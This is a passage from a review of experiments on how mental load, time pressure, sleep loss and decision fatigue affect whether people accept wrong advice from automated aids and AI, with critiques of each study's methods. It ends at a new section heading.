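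Automation did not lower the aviators' workload ratings. Ranes and colleagues take this as a sign that the aviators kept monitoring the automation rather than becoming complacent, but they did not analyse the eye-tracking data that could have confirmed it. The five-minute trials were also too short to test complacency well, since it took about 20 minutes to appear in a 1993 study.

The aviators also divided the tasks differently from the 1993 experiment. Without being prompted, they automated fuel management in 59 of 68 trials, tracking in 51 and system monitoring in only 24. They mostly automated the tasks that needed constant handling, which the 1993 participants had to do by hand while system monitoring was automated. Neither the aviators' general trust in technology nor their trust after each trial predicted how much automation they used.

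### From missed failures to accepted advice

The gauge experiments measure how often people miss failures of the automation they are supposed to monitor. When the automated routine overlooks a malfunction, nothing new appears on the screen for the person to accept or reject, so missing the malfunction is an omission error. Tan et al. discuss a similar difficulty with automation that becomes less reliable without any signal. The operator has to infer the change from a few scattered errors while continuing the task.

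A recommendation differs from a silent failure because it arrives at a particular moment and usually needs a response. Even a busy person has to notice it, and so has an occasion to check it. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* offers some evidence that this matters. Participants failed to detect the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm is closer to wrong advice, because the system reports something untrue. The rates at which people miss silent failures may therefore overstate how often they would accept a wrong recommendation. But one look at a gauge can expose a false alarm, whereas checking a diagnosis may take several readings and some thought.

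People who notice automated advice still need time to look for independent evidence, and other tasks compete for that time. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias. If so, multitasking should also make people check recommendations less well. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), a simulated air traffic control study, suggests one way that checking could fail. Participants used one form of automation that highlighted aircraft and a more advanced form, and either could fail. They missed more of the advanced automation's failures when the highlighting failed as well, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to decide where to look. A busy doctor who checked a recommendation by reading only the passages that the same software had highlighted could make a similar mistake.

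The results apply best to systems that are supposed to warn the user only when something is wrong, such as prescribing alerts, because the user's task is much like watching the gauges. They apply less well to systems that propose a diagnosis for the user to accept or reject. To study the effect of workload on those decisions, researchers have to vary it while people respond to both correct and incorrect recommendations.

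## Mental load and time pressure when people take advice

Researchers have also increased the mental load on people receiving recommendations by making the task harder, giving them something to remember at the same time, or limiting their time. A harder task can also give people a good reason to follow the advice, whereas a memory load or time limit doesn't change the question itself.

### Harder tasks

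Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2018), in *The Effect of Cognitive Load and Task Complexity on Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing*, had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in simulated cases. The students had correct, incorrect or no decision support, and some cases were more complex than others. The complex cases raised the students' mental load, but the students who missed prescribing errors had a lower load than those who did not.

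Overload does not seem to explain why some students missed errors, because they did not have a higher load than the students who caught them. Lyell and colleagues suggest that the students who missed errors put too little effort into the task, which fits Hockey's view that people partly choose how hard to work. If they are right, the danger was that students relied on the software to save effort, rather than that they had too much to do.

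Both readings have a problem with the direction of cause, because checking for errors can itself raise mental load. Suppose two students see the same case and the system gives no alert. One looks up the drug interactions, compares the doses and finds an error. The other sees no alert and moves on. The first student will probably show a higher load because of the extra checking. The second student's low load did not make her miss the error. She had a low load and missed the error because she did not check. The researchers controlled how complex the cases were, but the students decided how much to check.

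A state-detection system that treated high load as a warning sign would interrupt the student who was checking and leave the other one alone.

A task's difficulty also has two parts, how hard it is to solve and how hard it is to check someone else's solution. A long sum is hard both to do and to check, while a crossword answer may be hard to find but easy to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which people relied less on an AI's suggestion when verifying it took less effort than solving the task themselves. The checking formula would predict this, so the effect of a harder task should depend on which part is harder.

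Recent experiments on difficulty are inconclusive. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 36 students decided whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. In some sessions, an on-screen character suggested answers that were right either 82% or 50% of the time. The suggestions did not make the students more efficient in general, but their benefit was clearer on the difficult shapes. Students took longer to answer correctly when the suggestion was wrong, which suggests they noticed the conflict, like the students in Manzey and colleagues' simulation who slowed down and caught the error.

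Zhang and colleagues excluded four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the more reliable aid was wrong. The researchers took these low scores as a sign that the students were not engaging with the task. But there were only two possible answers, so each time a student and the aid were both wrong, they had given the same answer. The four may have been the students who accepted wrong advice most readily, so the results from the remaining 32 probably make the group look more careful than it was.

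People's beliefs about a task's difficulty may matter as much as the difficulty itself. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Schwark et al. in which people searching images used an automated aid more when the experimenters labelled the task difficult, regardless of its actual difficulty. When tasks labelled difficult also carried higher rewards, people tended to rely more on themselves.

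In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, Toker and Akgun found that participants used less AI-generated text as their assignments required more higher-order thinking. The participants may have thought harder about these assignments or found the AI's text less useful for them. The amount of AI text in an essay also does not show how much of that text was wrong.

A better test would vary both the difficulty of the task and the correctness of the advice. *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations* (Cao, 2026), registered in August 2026, describes such a test with about 600 planned participants in China and the United States, but it has no results yet. Its main outcome will be the accuracy of people's final answers. People will probably make more mistakes on difficult tasks anyway, so lower accuracy alone will not show that they accepted more wrong advice.

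### Something else to remember

Asking people to hold a number in mind is a cleaner way to add mental load because the advice and the question stay the same, but the evidence from this method is limited.

In *Trust in AI Under Pressure*, De Marco, Indraccolo and colleagues (2025) asked participants to choose between an answer attributed to an AI and one attributed to a human expert for each of 36 dilemmas. Some participants had to memorise eight digits before each dilemma and recall them afterwards, and they trusted the AI more than those who did not. The conference abstract gives no sample size or effect size. The study measured which adviser people preferred, and participants could not reject both answers. Many of the questions, such as which film to watch or how to resolve a moral conflict, had no correct answer.

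In *Unveiling users' algorithm trust*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 51 college students to estimate weights with an algorithm's help under different levels of cognitive load and time pressure. Load did not significantly change how much of the advice the students adopted, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest effect. Time pressure made them adopt more of it, but they afterwards rated their trust in the algorithm lower. This is another reason not to use a trust questionnaire as a substitute for measuring behaviour.

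Load may also affect how people learn whether an adviser is any good. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), published in *Human Factors* in August, examined whether load changes only some of the ways people update their trust from one trial to the next. Its subtitle refers to "evidence for selective pathway effects". If people under load are slower to notice that an adviser has become unreliable, they could go on accepting its advice for too long. However, a change in trust does not by itself show that someone will accept a wrong answer.

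### Thirty seconds with a chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people accepted wrong advice under a time limit. They call adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Their participants solved puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

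Participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer on some puzzles and to confidently give the tempting wrong answer on others. Of the 485 participants in the second experiment, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no time limit. Everyone also did one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No limit | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot when it was available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
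| Followed correct advice, having opened it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice, having opened it | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Solved the puzzle without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

Both groups accepted wrong advice at very high rates, slightly lower under the time limit. People with the time limit also opened the chatbot a little less often. Assuming people opened it equally often whether it was right or wrong, those with the limit followed it on about 36% of the puzzles where its answer was wrong, compared with 40% for those without.

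The larger drop was in following correct advice. At face value, the results suggest that the hurried group could not tell good advice from bad, since they followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. But the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, and some people may have opened the chatbot and then run out of time.

Shaw and Nave nevertheless conclude, from a pooled analysis of all their experiments, that time pressure increased surrender. When people consulted the chatbot and its advice was wrong, they either followed it, rejected it and solved the puzzle, or rejected it and still got the puzzle wrong. Under time pressure, the share who rejected the advice and solved the puzzle fell by about 12 percentage points to 6.2%, while the share who rejected it and got the puzzle wrong rose by about 8 points to 13.8%. That leaves about 80% who followed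 the wrong advice, compared with about 76% without time pressure.

Under time pressure, the odds of following the chatbot's wrong advice rather than rejecting it and solving the puzzle were about three times as high, but the 95% confidence interval runs from barely any increase to nearly tenfold. Most of the change came from people who rejected the advice but then lacked the time to find the right answer. Counting only final errors would have attributed their mistakes to the chatbot too. The time limit made people worse at the puzzles, but the evidence that it made them more likely to accept the advice is weak.

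The high acceptance rates also need careful interpretation, because many of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. Its wrong answer was the one people tend to think of first, and even with unlimited time, fewer than half solved the puzzle alone.

In their third experiment, with 450 participants, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. They accepted 57.7% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 80.0% for the others. They also followed more of the correct advice, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they weren't just more suspicious of the chatbot. Pay gave them a reason to check and feedback showed them that the chatbot could be wrong, but the experiment combined the two, so we can't tell which mattered more.

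The 22-point fall is far larger than any effect the time limit had on acceptance. It suggests that many people in the unpaid group could have caught the errors but did not try, which is closer to Lyell and colleagues' account of low effort than to overload. Puzzles given to strangers on the internet are a fairly weak test of how professionals would behave. In *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026), Shaw says that the experiments demonstrate the phenomenon cleanly but do not map how people use AI in practice.

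### Timers that change habits

An experiment with a gentler time limit did find more acceptance under time pressure. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers counted how often people gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best, which is a slightly broader measure than acceptance of wrong advice. Participants under time pressure saw a clock count down from 60 seconds for each alien and turn red at zero, but they could still answer after that.

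In the first experiment, 159 people each worked both with and without the clock. When the AI's recommendation appeared with the question, people accepted 51% of the poor recommendations without the clock and 56% with it. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13). But people who had worked with the clock kept up their faster pace after it disappeared, so the comparison was partly between time pressure and its after-effects.

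Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which each of 316 people worked either with or without the clock throughout. This time, when the advice came with the question, people under time pressure accepted significantly more poor recommendations than people without the clock (p = 0.008). Among people under pressure, those who saw the advice at the start also accepted more poor recommendations than those who had to answer before seeing it. Without the clock, there was no significant difference between these two groups.

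If people keep rushing after a deadline has passed, a system that monitors only current time pressure would miss some of its effects. In both experiments, people who accepted many poor recommendations in the first half also tended to do so in the second. How someone responded to the last few wrong answers might therefore be a better predictor of whether they will accept the next one than how busy they are.

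### Pathologists on a countdown

Professionals have more knowledge with which to check the advice. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in tissue images were tumour cells. They judged 20 images alone, and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second time limit.

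The researchers counted the cases in which an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing, and the expert then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the time limit and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each. Those totals include estimates for which the AI was right, so the experts must have followed it to the wrong side in more than 7% of the cases where it was wrong.

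The time limit did affect how far experts moved toward the AI's estimate. Rosbach and colleagues measured the weight of the advice on a scale from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted). An expert who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% scores 0.5. The average rose from 0.49 without the limit to 0.55 with it. When experts gave up a correct judgement, their final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it, but each condition had only 19 such cases, too few to be sure of the difference.

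Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, analysed the same data with a statistical model and again found that pathologists gave more weight to the AI's estimate and less to their own first estimate under the time limit. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that pathologists usually followed advice more closely when it was near their own estimate. Under time pressure, this preference weakened and they moved more readily towards advice that contradicted their estimate.

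These results call for caution because no group made both estimates without the AI, so we can't tell how much the experts' answers would have shifted anyway. Someone who says 24% one week and 26% two weeks later has crossed the threshold without any AI advice, and a ten-second limit probably makes answers less steady. Relying on the AI was also sensible on average. Working alone, the experts were off by 13.6 points without the time limit and 15.3 with it, while with the AI they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. Since their own estimates were less accurate under the limit, they had good reason to give the AI's more weight.

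Older studies of automated aids also had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment by Rice et al. in which time pressure increased people's dependence on automation and one by Rieger and Manzey in which time pressure reduced it. Swaroop and colleagues describe research in which reliance rose or fell depending on the task and on when during the decision the time pressure began.

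### When burdensome advice is ignored

Considering advice is itself work. A person has to read it, compare it with their own view and decide what to do about any conflict. Someone can avoid this work equally well by accepting the advice or by ignoring it.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) collects several examples of people ignoring advice. Lebovitz et al. studied radiologists in three hospital departments. In two of them, the radiologists stopped taking the AI's results into account because they found it so demanding to reconcile those results with their own judgement. You et al. found that people took less algorithmic advice when it was more burdensome to process, and Wogalter and Usher reported that people complied less with recommendations under greater burden. Ancker et al. found that clinicians accepted fewer recommendations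 when they received many.

Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether people would be more receptive to an AI's advice if it sometimes withheld advice. Their 455 participants made eight financial decisions, choosing an answer each time before hearing from the AI. The AI always gave advice to one group but withheld it from the other on two of the first six decisions. The researchers then counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two.

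| Participants' view of their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High (top 30%) | 38.2% switched | 53.3% switched |
| Lower | 73.4% switched | 68.1% switched |

People who considered themselves skilled took more advice when they had received less of it. The fall among the others was not statistically significant. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference between the groups to the burden of repeatedly weighing the AI's recommendations against one's own judgement.

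That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. The researchers told one group that the AI would speak only when its input was likely to help, which might make anyone take it more seriously. The other group received recommendations when the first group heard nothing, and these advised them to change their answer even if it was already a good one. Participants also rated the burden at the end, so their ratings could reflect how they had handled the advice, as the students' load may have done in Lyell and colleagues' experiment. All the AI's advice was sound, so the results show people rejecting good advice but not how they respond to wrong advice.

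The order of events may explain some of the disagreement between these studies. Wolczynski's participants had already chosen an answer, and the screen showed it again after the advice, so keeping it was easiest. A radiologist who has read a scan is in a similar position. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chatbot before working anything out, and copying its answer was then easiest. If load pushes people towards whatever takes least effort, it should raise acceptance when the advice comes first and lower it when people have already chosen an answer. Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment fits this prediction fairly well. Shaw and Nave's result does not, because their time limit hardly changed acceptance even though copying was easy.

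### The experiments compared

The fourth column shows which studies measured wrong-advice acceptance.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Outcome measured | Wrong-advice acceptance? | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | Task difficulty | Mental load and prescribing errors | In part: errors missed with incorrect support | Harder cases raised load, but students who missed errors had lower load |
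| Zhang and colleagues | Task difficulty | Speed and accuracy with right and wrong suggestions | Indirectly, through accuracy when the suggestion was wrong | Suggestions helped more clearly on difficult shapes |
| Toker and Akgun | Task difficulty | Amount of AI-generated text | No | Less reliance on harder work |
| De Marco and colleagues | Memory load | Choice between AI and human answers | No | More trust in AI (conference abstract) |
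| Yang and colleagues | Cognitive load | Adoption of advice | No | No significant effect |
| Yang and colleagues | Time pressure | Adoption of advice | No | More adoption, but lower trust ratings afterwards |
| Shaw and Nave, second experiment | 30-second limit | Following a chatbot | Yes | Little change (74.6% to 72.3%) |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment | Pay and feedback | Following a chatbot | Yes | Large fall (80.0% to 57.7%) |
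| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment | 60-second clock, same people with and without | Accepting wrong or second-best advice | Yes, broadly defined | No significant rise |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 60-second clock, different people with and without | Accepting wrong or second-best advice | Yes, broadly defined | Rise when the advice came with the question |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10-second limit | Correct judgements given up, and weight of advice | Yes, narrowly defined | Same frequency, but more weight on advice |
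| Wolczynski and colleagues | Advice always or only sometimes | Switching to sound advice | No | Less frequent advice raised acceptance among self-rated experts |

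## Sleep loss and long working hours

Challen and colleagues' remark about the end of a shift is about tiredness, which experiments with time limits and second tasks do not test. Few researchers have given sleepy people wrong advice to accept or reject. In the most direct test, sleepy people accepted less of the wrong advice than alert people did.

### Twenty hours awake

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) had 32 engineering students run a simulated life-support system, similar to the one in Manzey and colleagues' study of checking. Each student did one session between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. and another between 4 and 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The sessions were a week apart, and half the students did the night session first. For most of each session, an automated aid diagnosed the faults. The researchers told the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and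 warned them to check its diagnoses.

The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions before giving a wrong one late in the second. Half the students saw the wrong diagnosis during the day and half at night.

At night, students opened 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% by day. They also took longer to order a repair (22.7 seconds compared with 19.6). Sleepiness may have simply slowed them down, but that doesn't explain why they opened more readings. Only 1 of the 16 students given the wrong diagnosis at night followed it, compared with 7 of the 16 given it by day.

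The samples were small. If sleep loss had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test). One more error at night would have raised that figure to about 11%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large increase in acceptance of wrong advice after sleep loss than for a reduction of any particular size.

Among the daytime students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study, the 7 who followed the wrong diagnosis opened an average of 75.5% of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 94.9% for the 9 who rejected it. Those 7 had also been checking less as the session went on. When the wrong diagnosis came, they opened 61.5% of the readings they needed, while the other 9 opened all of them.

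A record of clicks would have missed many of the errors in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, but in this study it would have been much more useful than a measure of sleepiness. A system that offered help only to sleepy students would have helped the night group, where 15 of 16 caught the error without help, but not the 7 daytime students who missed it.

### Why the sleepy students were careful

The students' extra care had drawbacks. They rated the work as more effortful at night, and as the night went on they became slower at clicking an icon that appeared from time to time to confirm a radio link. Their performance on another side task, recording carbon dioxide levels every minute, did not decline.

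This mostly fits Hockey's idea that tired people protect their main goal and let lesser ones slip. The researchers had ranked the goals in advance by making diagnosing and managing faults the primary task. But they had also thought tired students might save effort by checking less, and Hockey's model could have explained that result too.

Reichenbach and colleagues suggest two other reasons. The first is that people may take fewer risks when they lack sleep, as some research has found after up to 36 hours awake. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, a review, reports that fatigued people tend to value short-term rewards more than long-term ones, which would instead make it tempting to skip a check. The second is that the students may have opened readings to keep themselves awake. If so, the result may apply only to quiet work. A nurse on a busy ward at 4 a.m.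 already has plenty of work to keep her awake, and extra checks would compete with that work.

The students were sleepy but not severely impaired, with an average reaction time on the Psychomotor Vigilance Task of 309 milliseconds at night and 293 by day. They also had four hours of training and had to pass a test before the experiment, so they knew which readings to open for each fault. According to *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making (2000)*, short-term sleep loss tends to spare complex tasks that follow rules, apparently because people find them interesting and try harder. It does more damage when people have to revise a plan or deal with something unexpected. A doctor who has to work out what evidence would contradict a diagnosis may therefore cope less well than these students did.

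Results from the last 40 minutes of each session, when the students had to work without the aid, gave some support to this distinction. Half of the students had used a version that only diagnosed faults, and the others had used one that also carried out the repair once they confirmed it. The second version protected sleepy students better while it was available, and they identified faults as quickly at night as by day. After it was removed, however, they were considerably slower at night. Students who had used the simpler version had no more trouble returning to manual work at night than by day.

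### Early mornings without a sleepless night

In Reichenbach's night session, participants had been awake for a long time and were tested at an hour when most people are sleepy anyway. Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tried to separate these two effects in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*. They tested 49 people on a similar simulation at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m., without keeping anyone up all night.

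The early group again monitored more before the aid's first failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, they took more steps to verify it than they had for the previous, correct one, while the afternoon group took no more steps than before. But the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. On average, only 17% of the repairs that participants tried for that fault were correct.

The accuracy figures do not support Clegg and colleagues' claim that the extra engagement helped the early group diagnose the fault. The engagement may not have helped because these participants had only 30 to 40 minutes of instruction on the simulation and five minutes of practice, so some may have opened the right readings without knowing what they meant.

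The same researchers also tested 47 people on the NASA task battery at either 5 a.m. or 5 p.m. Most results were about the same at both times, but participants detected a red warning light 85% of the time in the afternoon and 64% in the early morning. This drop appeared only when the tracking task was difficult. Other participants had rated this kind of monitoring as boring and unimportant. A tired person might therefore check a diagnosis carefully when prompted by an alarm but miss a problem that doesn't trigger one.

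### Sonar operators over 24 hours

In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) had 36 active-duty military personnel search sonar images of the sea floor for threatening objects, a job they had trained for. An automatic system drew a dashed circle around anything it classified as a target, and the operator accepted or rejected each circle. Some circles were wrong. The researchers withheld the error rate for security reasons, but it did not change between sessions.

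Each person did four sessions without sleeping in between, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. One of the two daytime sessions had no circles, so the daytime column in the table shows whichever session included them. Ratings on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale rose from about 4 in the daytime to about 8 the next morning.

| | Daytime | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
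| Wrong circles accepted | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Correct circles rejected | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Time to finish | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |
| Confidence in false alarms (1 to 5) | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.46 |
| Trust in the system (1 to 7) | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

Smith and colleagues analysed these results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For accepting wrong circles, the Bayes factor was about 1, so the data gave no evidence for or against a change. For rejecting correct circles, it was almost 10 in favour of no change.

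The biggest problem is practice, because participants were always most tired in their last session. In the daytime sessions, people who used the circles first, at 7 a.m., accepted 30.9% of the wrong ones, while those who used them second, at 6 p.m., accepted 22.7%, which is close to both overnight figures. The two groups were about equally sleepy, so sleepiness can't explain the gap, although chance could. Practice may therefore account for most of the apparent improvement overnight. It could also have hidden some harm from fatigue. If practice alone would have reduced acceptance to 15%, for example, then 23% the next morning would mean that fatigue had raised it by 8 percentage points.

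Practice may also help explain why operators finished much faster the next morning, so their speed isn't clear evidence of carelessness. Among people working without the circles, those in their second daytime session took 73 minutes, compared with 105 for those in their first. The researchers recorded what tired operators accepted, but not how thoroughly they examined an object before accepting a circle. Because nobody worked without the circles at night, the experiment can't show whether the system helped tired operators stay accurate.

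More worryingly, operators became more confident in their false alarms, which included wrong circles they had accepted and objects they had misjudged themselves, but not in their correct detections. In the daytime, a randomly chosen correct detection had about a 75% chance of receiving a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen false alarm, counting ties as half. By the next morning, this had fallen to 70%. The navy uses these ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object, so a confident mistake may do more harm than a hesitant one.

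Smith and colleagues attribute the lower trust mainly to fatigue, partly because participants did not report feeling more familiar with the system as the sessions went on. But by then participants had also seen more of the system's mistakes. Their trust fell without a clear change in how many circles they accepted, which is another case in which answers to a trust questionnaire did not match behaviour.

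### When the automation causes the fatigue

Automation can also make its users tired by giving them too little to do. In *Asleep behind the automated wheel*, Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues put 60 people in a motorway simulator. Half had slept just under five hours on average and drove in the late evening, and the other half had slept nearly eight hours and drove in the daytime. Within each group, some drove manually and others supervised a self-driving car. Trained raters judged the participants' sleepiness from signs such as yawning and long blinks.

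Half of the sleep-deprived people in the self-driving car had reached an intermediate level of sleepiness after 25 minutes, while sleep-deprived manual drivers took about 40 minutes. Well-rested people reached that level after about 35 minutes in the self-driving car, but well-rested manual drivers never got beyond light fatigue. Several people in the self-driving car closed their eyes for long periods or fell asleep. This is the passive fatigue that Chong and Baldwin described.

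The researchers then gave the drivers a difficult situation in which they had to take over from the automation. Drivers short of sleep took an average of 3.2 seconds to switch it off, compared with 2.4 seconds for the rested drivers. This difference was marginal, but it probably understates the effect of drowsiness, because the rested drivers had been in the car for about an hour and were drowsy too. The car also prompted the drivers to take over. A drowsy driver who has to notice an error without a prompt could do much worse, but the researchers did not test that.

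Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied errors that came without a warning. In three half-hour sessions, 204 students managed simulated air traffic with automation that either highlighted aircraft that might come too close or moved them apart. The automation missed 6 of the 30 conflicts, which the students had to resolve themselves. Every three minutes, the students rated their fatigue, workload and trust from 1 to 10.

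Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when they felt more tired than usual. For each point of fatigue above a student's own average, the odds of resolving a conflict fell by a factor of 1.4. A student who would normally resolve 70% of them would then resolve about 63%. Workload had a larger effect, lowering the odds by a factor of 1.75 for each extra point. Higher trust was associated with better performance.

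This is evidence that fatigue is associated with omission errors, but the researchers did not manipulate fatigue, so something else that changed during the session, such as boredom, could have affected both the students' fatigue and their performance. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students who were not very tired to begin with resolved missed conflicts faster when their fatigue rose, but the new experiment did not reproduce this. When the researchers analysed the two kinds of automation separately, fatigue predicted missed conflicts only with the kind that highlighted aircraft, although a direct test found no reliable difference between the two.

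### Decision fatigue over a working day

Most people who work long hours do not stay up all night. The usual argument is that making decisions is itself tiring, so people make worse decisions or choose the easiest option as an ordinary day goes on. Researchers call this "decision fatigue".

The best-known evidence comes from parole hearings in Israel. SUE Behavioural Design's *Decision fatigue at work*, a company blog post, describes how Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed more than a thousand decisions that eight judges made over ten months. *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue* reports that the share of favourable rulings fell from 65% at the start of a session to 0% at the end. It was high again after a food break. Refusing parole keeps things as they are, so the pattern looks like tired judges taking the easy option.

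The magazine *Success* reports a later analysis in which even a perfectly rational judge who wasn't tired could produce the same pattern through the scheduling of cases. If favourable rulings take longer to hear and explain, and a judge avoids starting a long case just before lunch, the last cases before each break will be mostly refusals. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, write that most critics thought the size of the effect was exaggerated. They also mention an unpublished replication that found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges with mixed results.

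The theory behind decision fatigue has also been challenged. It grew out of Roy Baumeister's work on "ego depletion", the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested this idea on 2,141 people using a single preregistered procedure. Risely's blog post *Decision fatigue* gives the combined effect as 0.04 standard deviations, which is close to zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. This counts against one explanation of why people might decide badly at the end of a day, but it does not show that they decide well after ten hours at work.

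### Tired clinicians in the field

Several studies have looked for decision fatigue in clinicians' records. *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue* describes a study of 204 primary care physicians, who prescribed more antibiotics of doubtful or no benefit as a three-hour session went on. Another study, of about 4,000 health care workers, found that hand washing fell by 8% over a shift. Like checking automated advice, hand washing is easy to skip when nothing prompts it. But decision fatigue may not be the cause of these changes, because patients who come late in a session may differ from those who come early, and clinicians may be running late.

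Telephone helplines make for fairer comparisons, because nurses take calls as they come. In *Clinical decisions and time since rest break (2019)*, Allan et al. analysed about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on Scotland's NHS 24 line. The odds that a nurse would arrange for the caller to see someone the same day rose by 5.5% with each call since the nurse's last break, according to a Patient Safety Learning summary. At that rate, the odds would be about 62% higher on the tenth call after a break than on the first. The time since the start of the shift made no significant difference. A same-day appointment is the cautious choice, so the tired nurses may have wasted appointments more than they endangered anyone.

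Andersson and colleagues ran a stricter test on a similar Swedish helpline. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before they had access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. They predicted that tired nurses would rate cases as more urgent and would more often give their usual rating for that type of problem.

Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. This appears to support the first prediction, but people who ring at midnight may be more seriously ill, and other services are closed. The researchers therefore compared nurses taking calls during the same afternoon hours. Those on the morning shift had worked an average of 6.5 hours and handled about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked just over half an hour. The researchers also compared calls before and after breaks. These comparisons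 used between 2,779 and 9,648 calls, far fewer than the study's total.

The results supported neither prediction. In the afternoon comparison, the more tired nurses rated cases 0.07 points more urgent on a scale from 0 to 4, with a 95% credible interval from just below zero to about 0.15. In the comparison around breaks, both estimates were small and in the opposite direction to the prediction. A large effect of fatigue on these decisions is therefore unlikely.

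Andersson and colleagues put the case more strongly, reporting that the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one. That ratio depends heavily on what they assumed about the size of the effect before seeing the data. For urgency, they put more than two-thirds of the weight on differences too large for the rating scale to record, which makes any small effect look like no effect. If they had assumed effects of about a fifth of a standard deviation, roughly the size they were looking for, the afternoon result for urgency would have barely favoured either hypothesis, so the narrow range of estimates is better evidence than the ratio.

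The researchers had no data on how the nurses used the decision-support system that guided them through each caller's symptoms, which is the study's most important omission for understanding automated advice. A tired nurse who stopped thinking for herself might fall back on her usual rating or accept the system's suggestion, and only the first would have shown up in the results. The researchers also did not measure whether the ratings were correct.

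### AI advice late in a shift

A limited search found no studies, in radiology or any other clinical work, that compared how often clinicians accept wrong AI advice early and late in a shift. *Fatigue in radiology*, a review, reports good evidence that fatigue affects error rates in radiology and elsewhere in medicine, and calls for research on how AI might change the causes of radiologists' fatigue. Remedies have been hard to find. In the largest trial the review describes, changing the order in which readers saw mammograms did not help.

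A higher error rate late in the day does not show that radiologists are checking AI advice less. A tired radiologist working without AI may miss a tumour that it would have pointed out. If her reading gets worse while the AI's stays the same, she has good reason to give its suggestions more weight, as Rosbach's pathologists did under a time limit.

The method for a direct test already exists. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that seemed to come from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

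Researchers could give the same radiologists comparable sets of mammograms at the start and end of a long shift. Both sets would need to include some cases without AI suggestions, to separate worse reading from greater acceptance of the AI's mistakes. Varying the order of the sessions would control for the practice effects that make the sonar results hard to interpret.

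## Fatigue caused by alerts and approval requests

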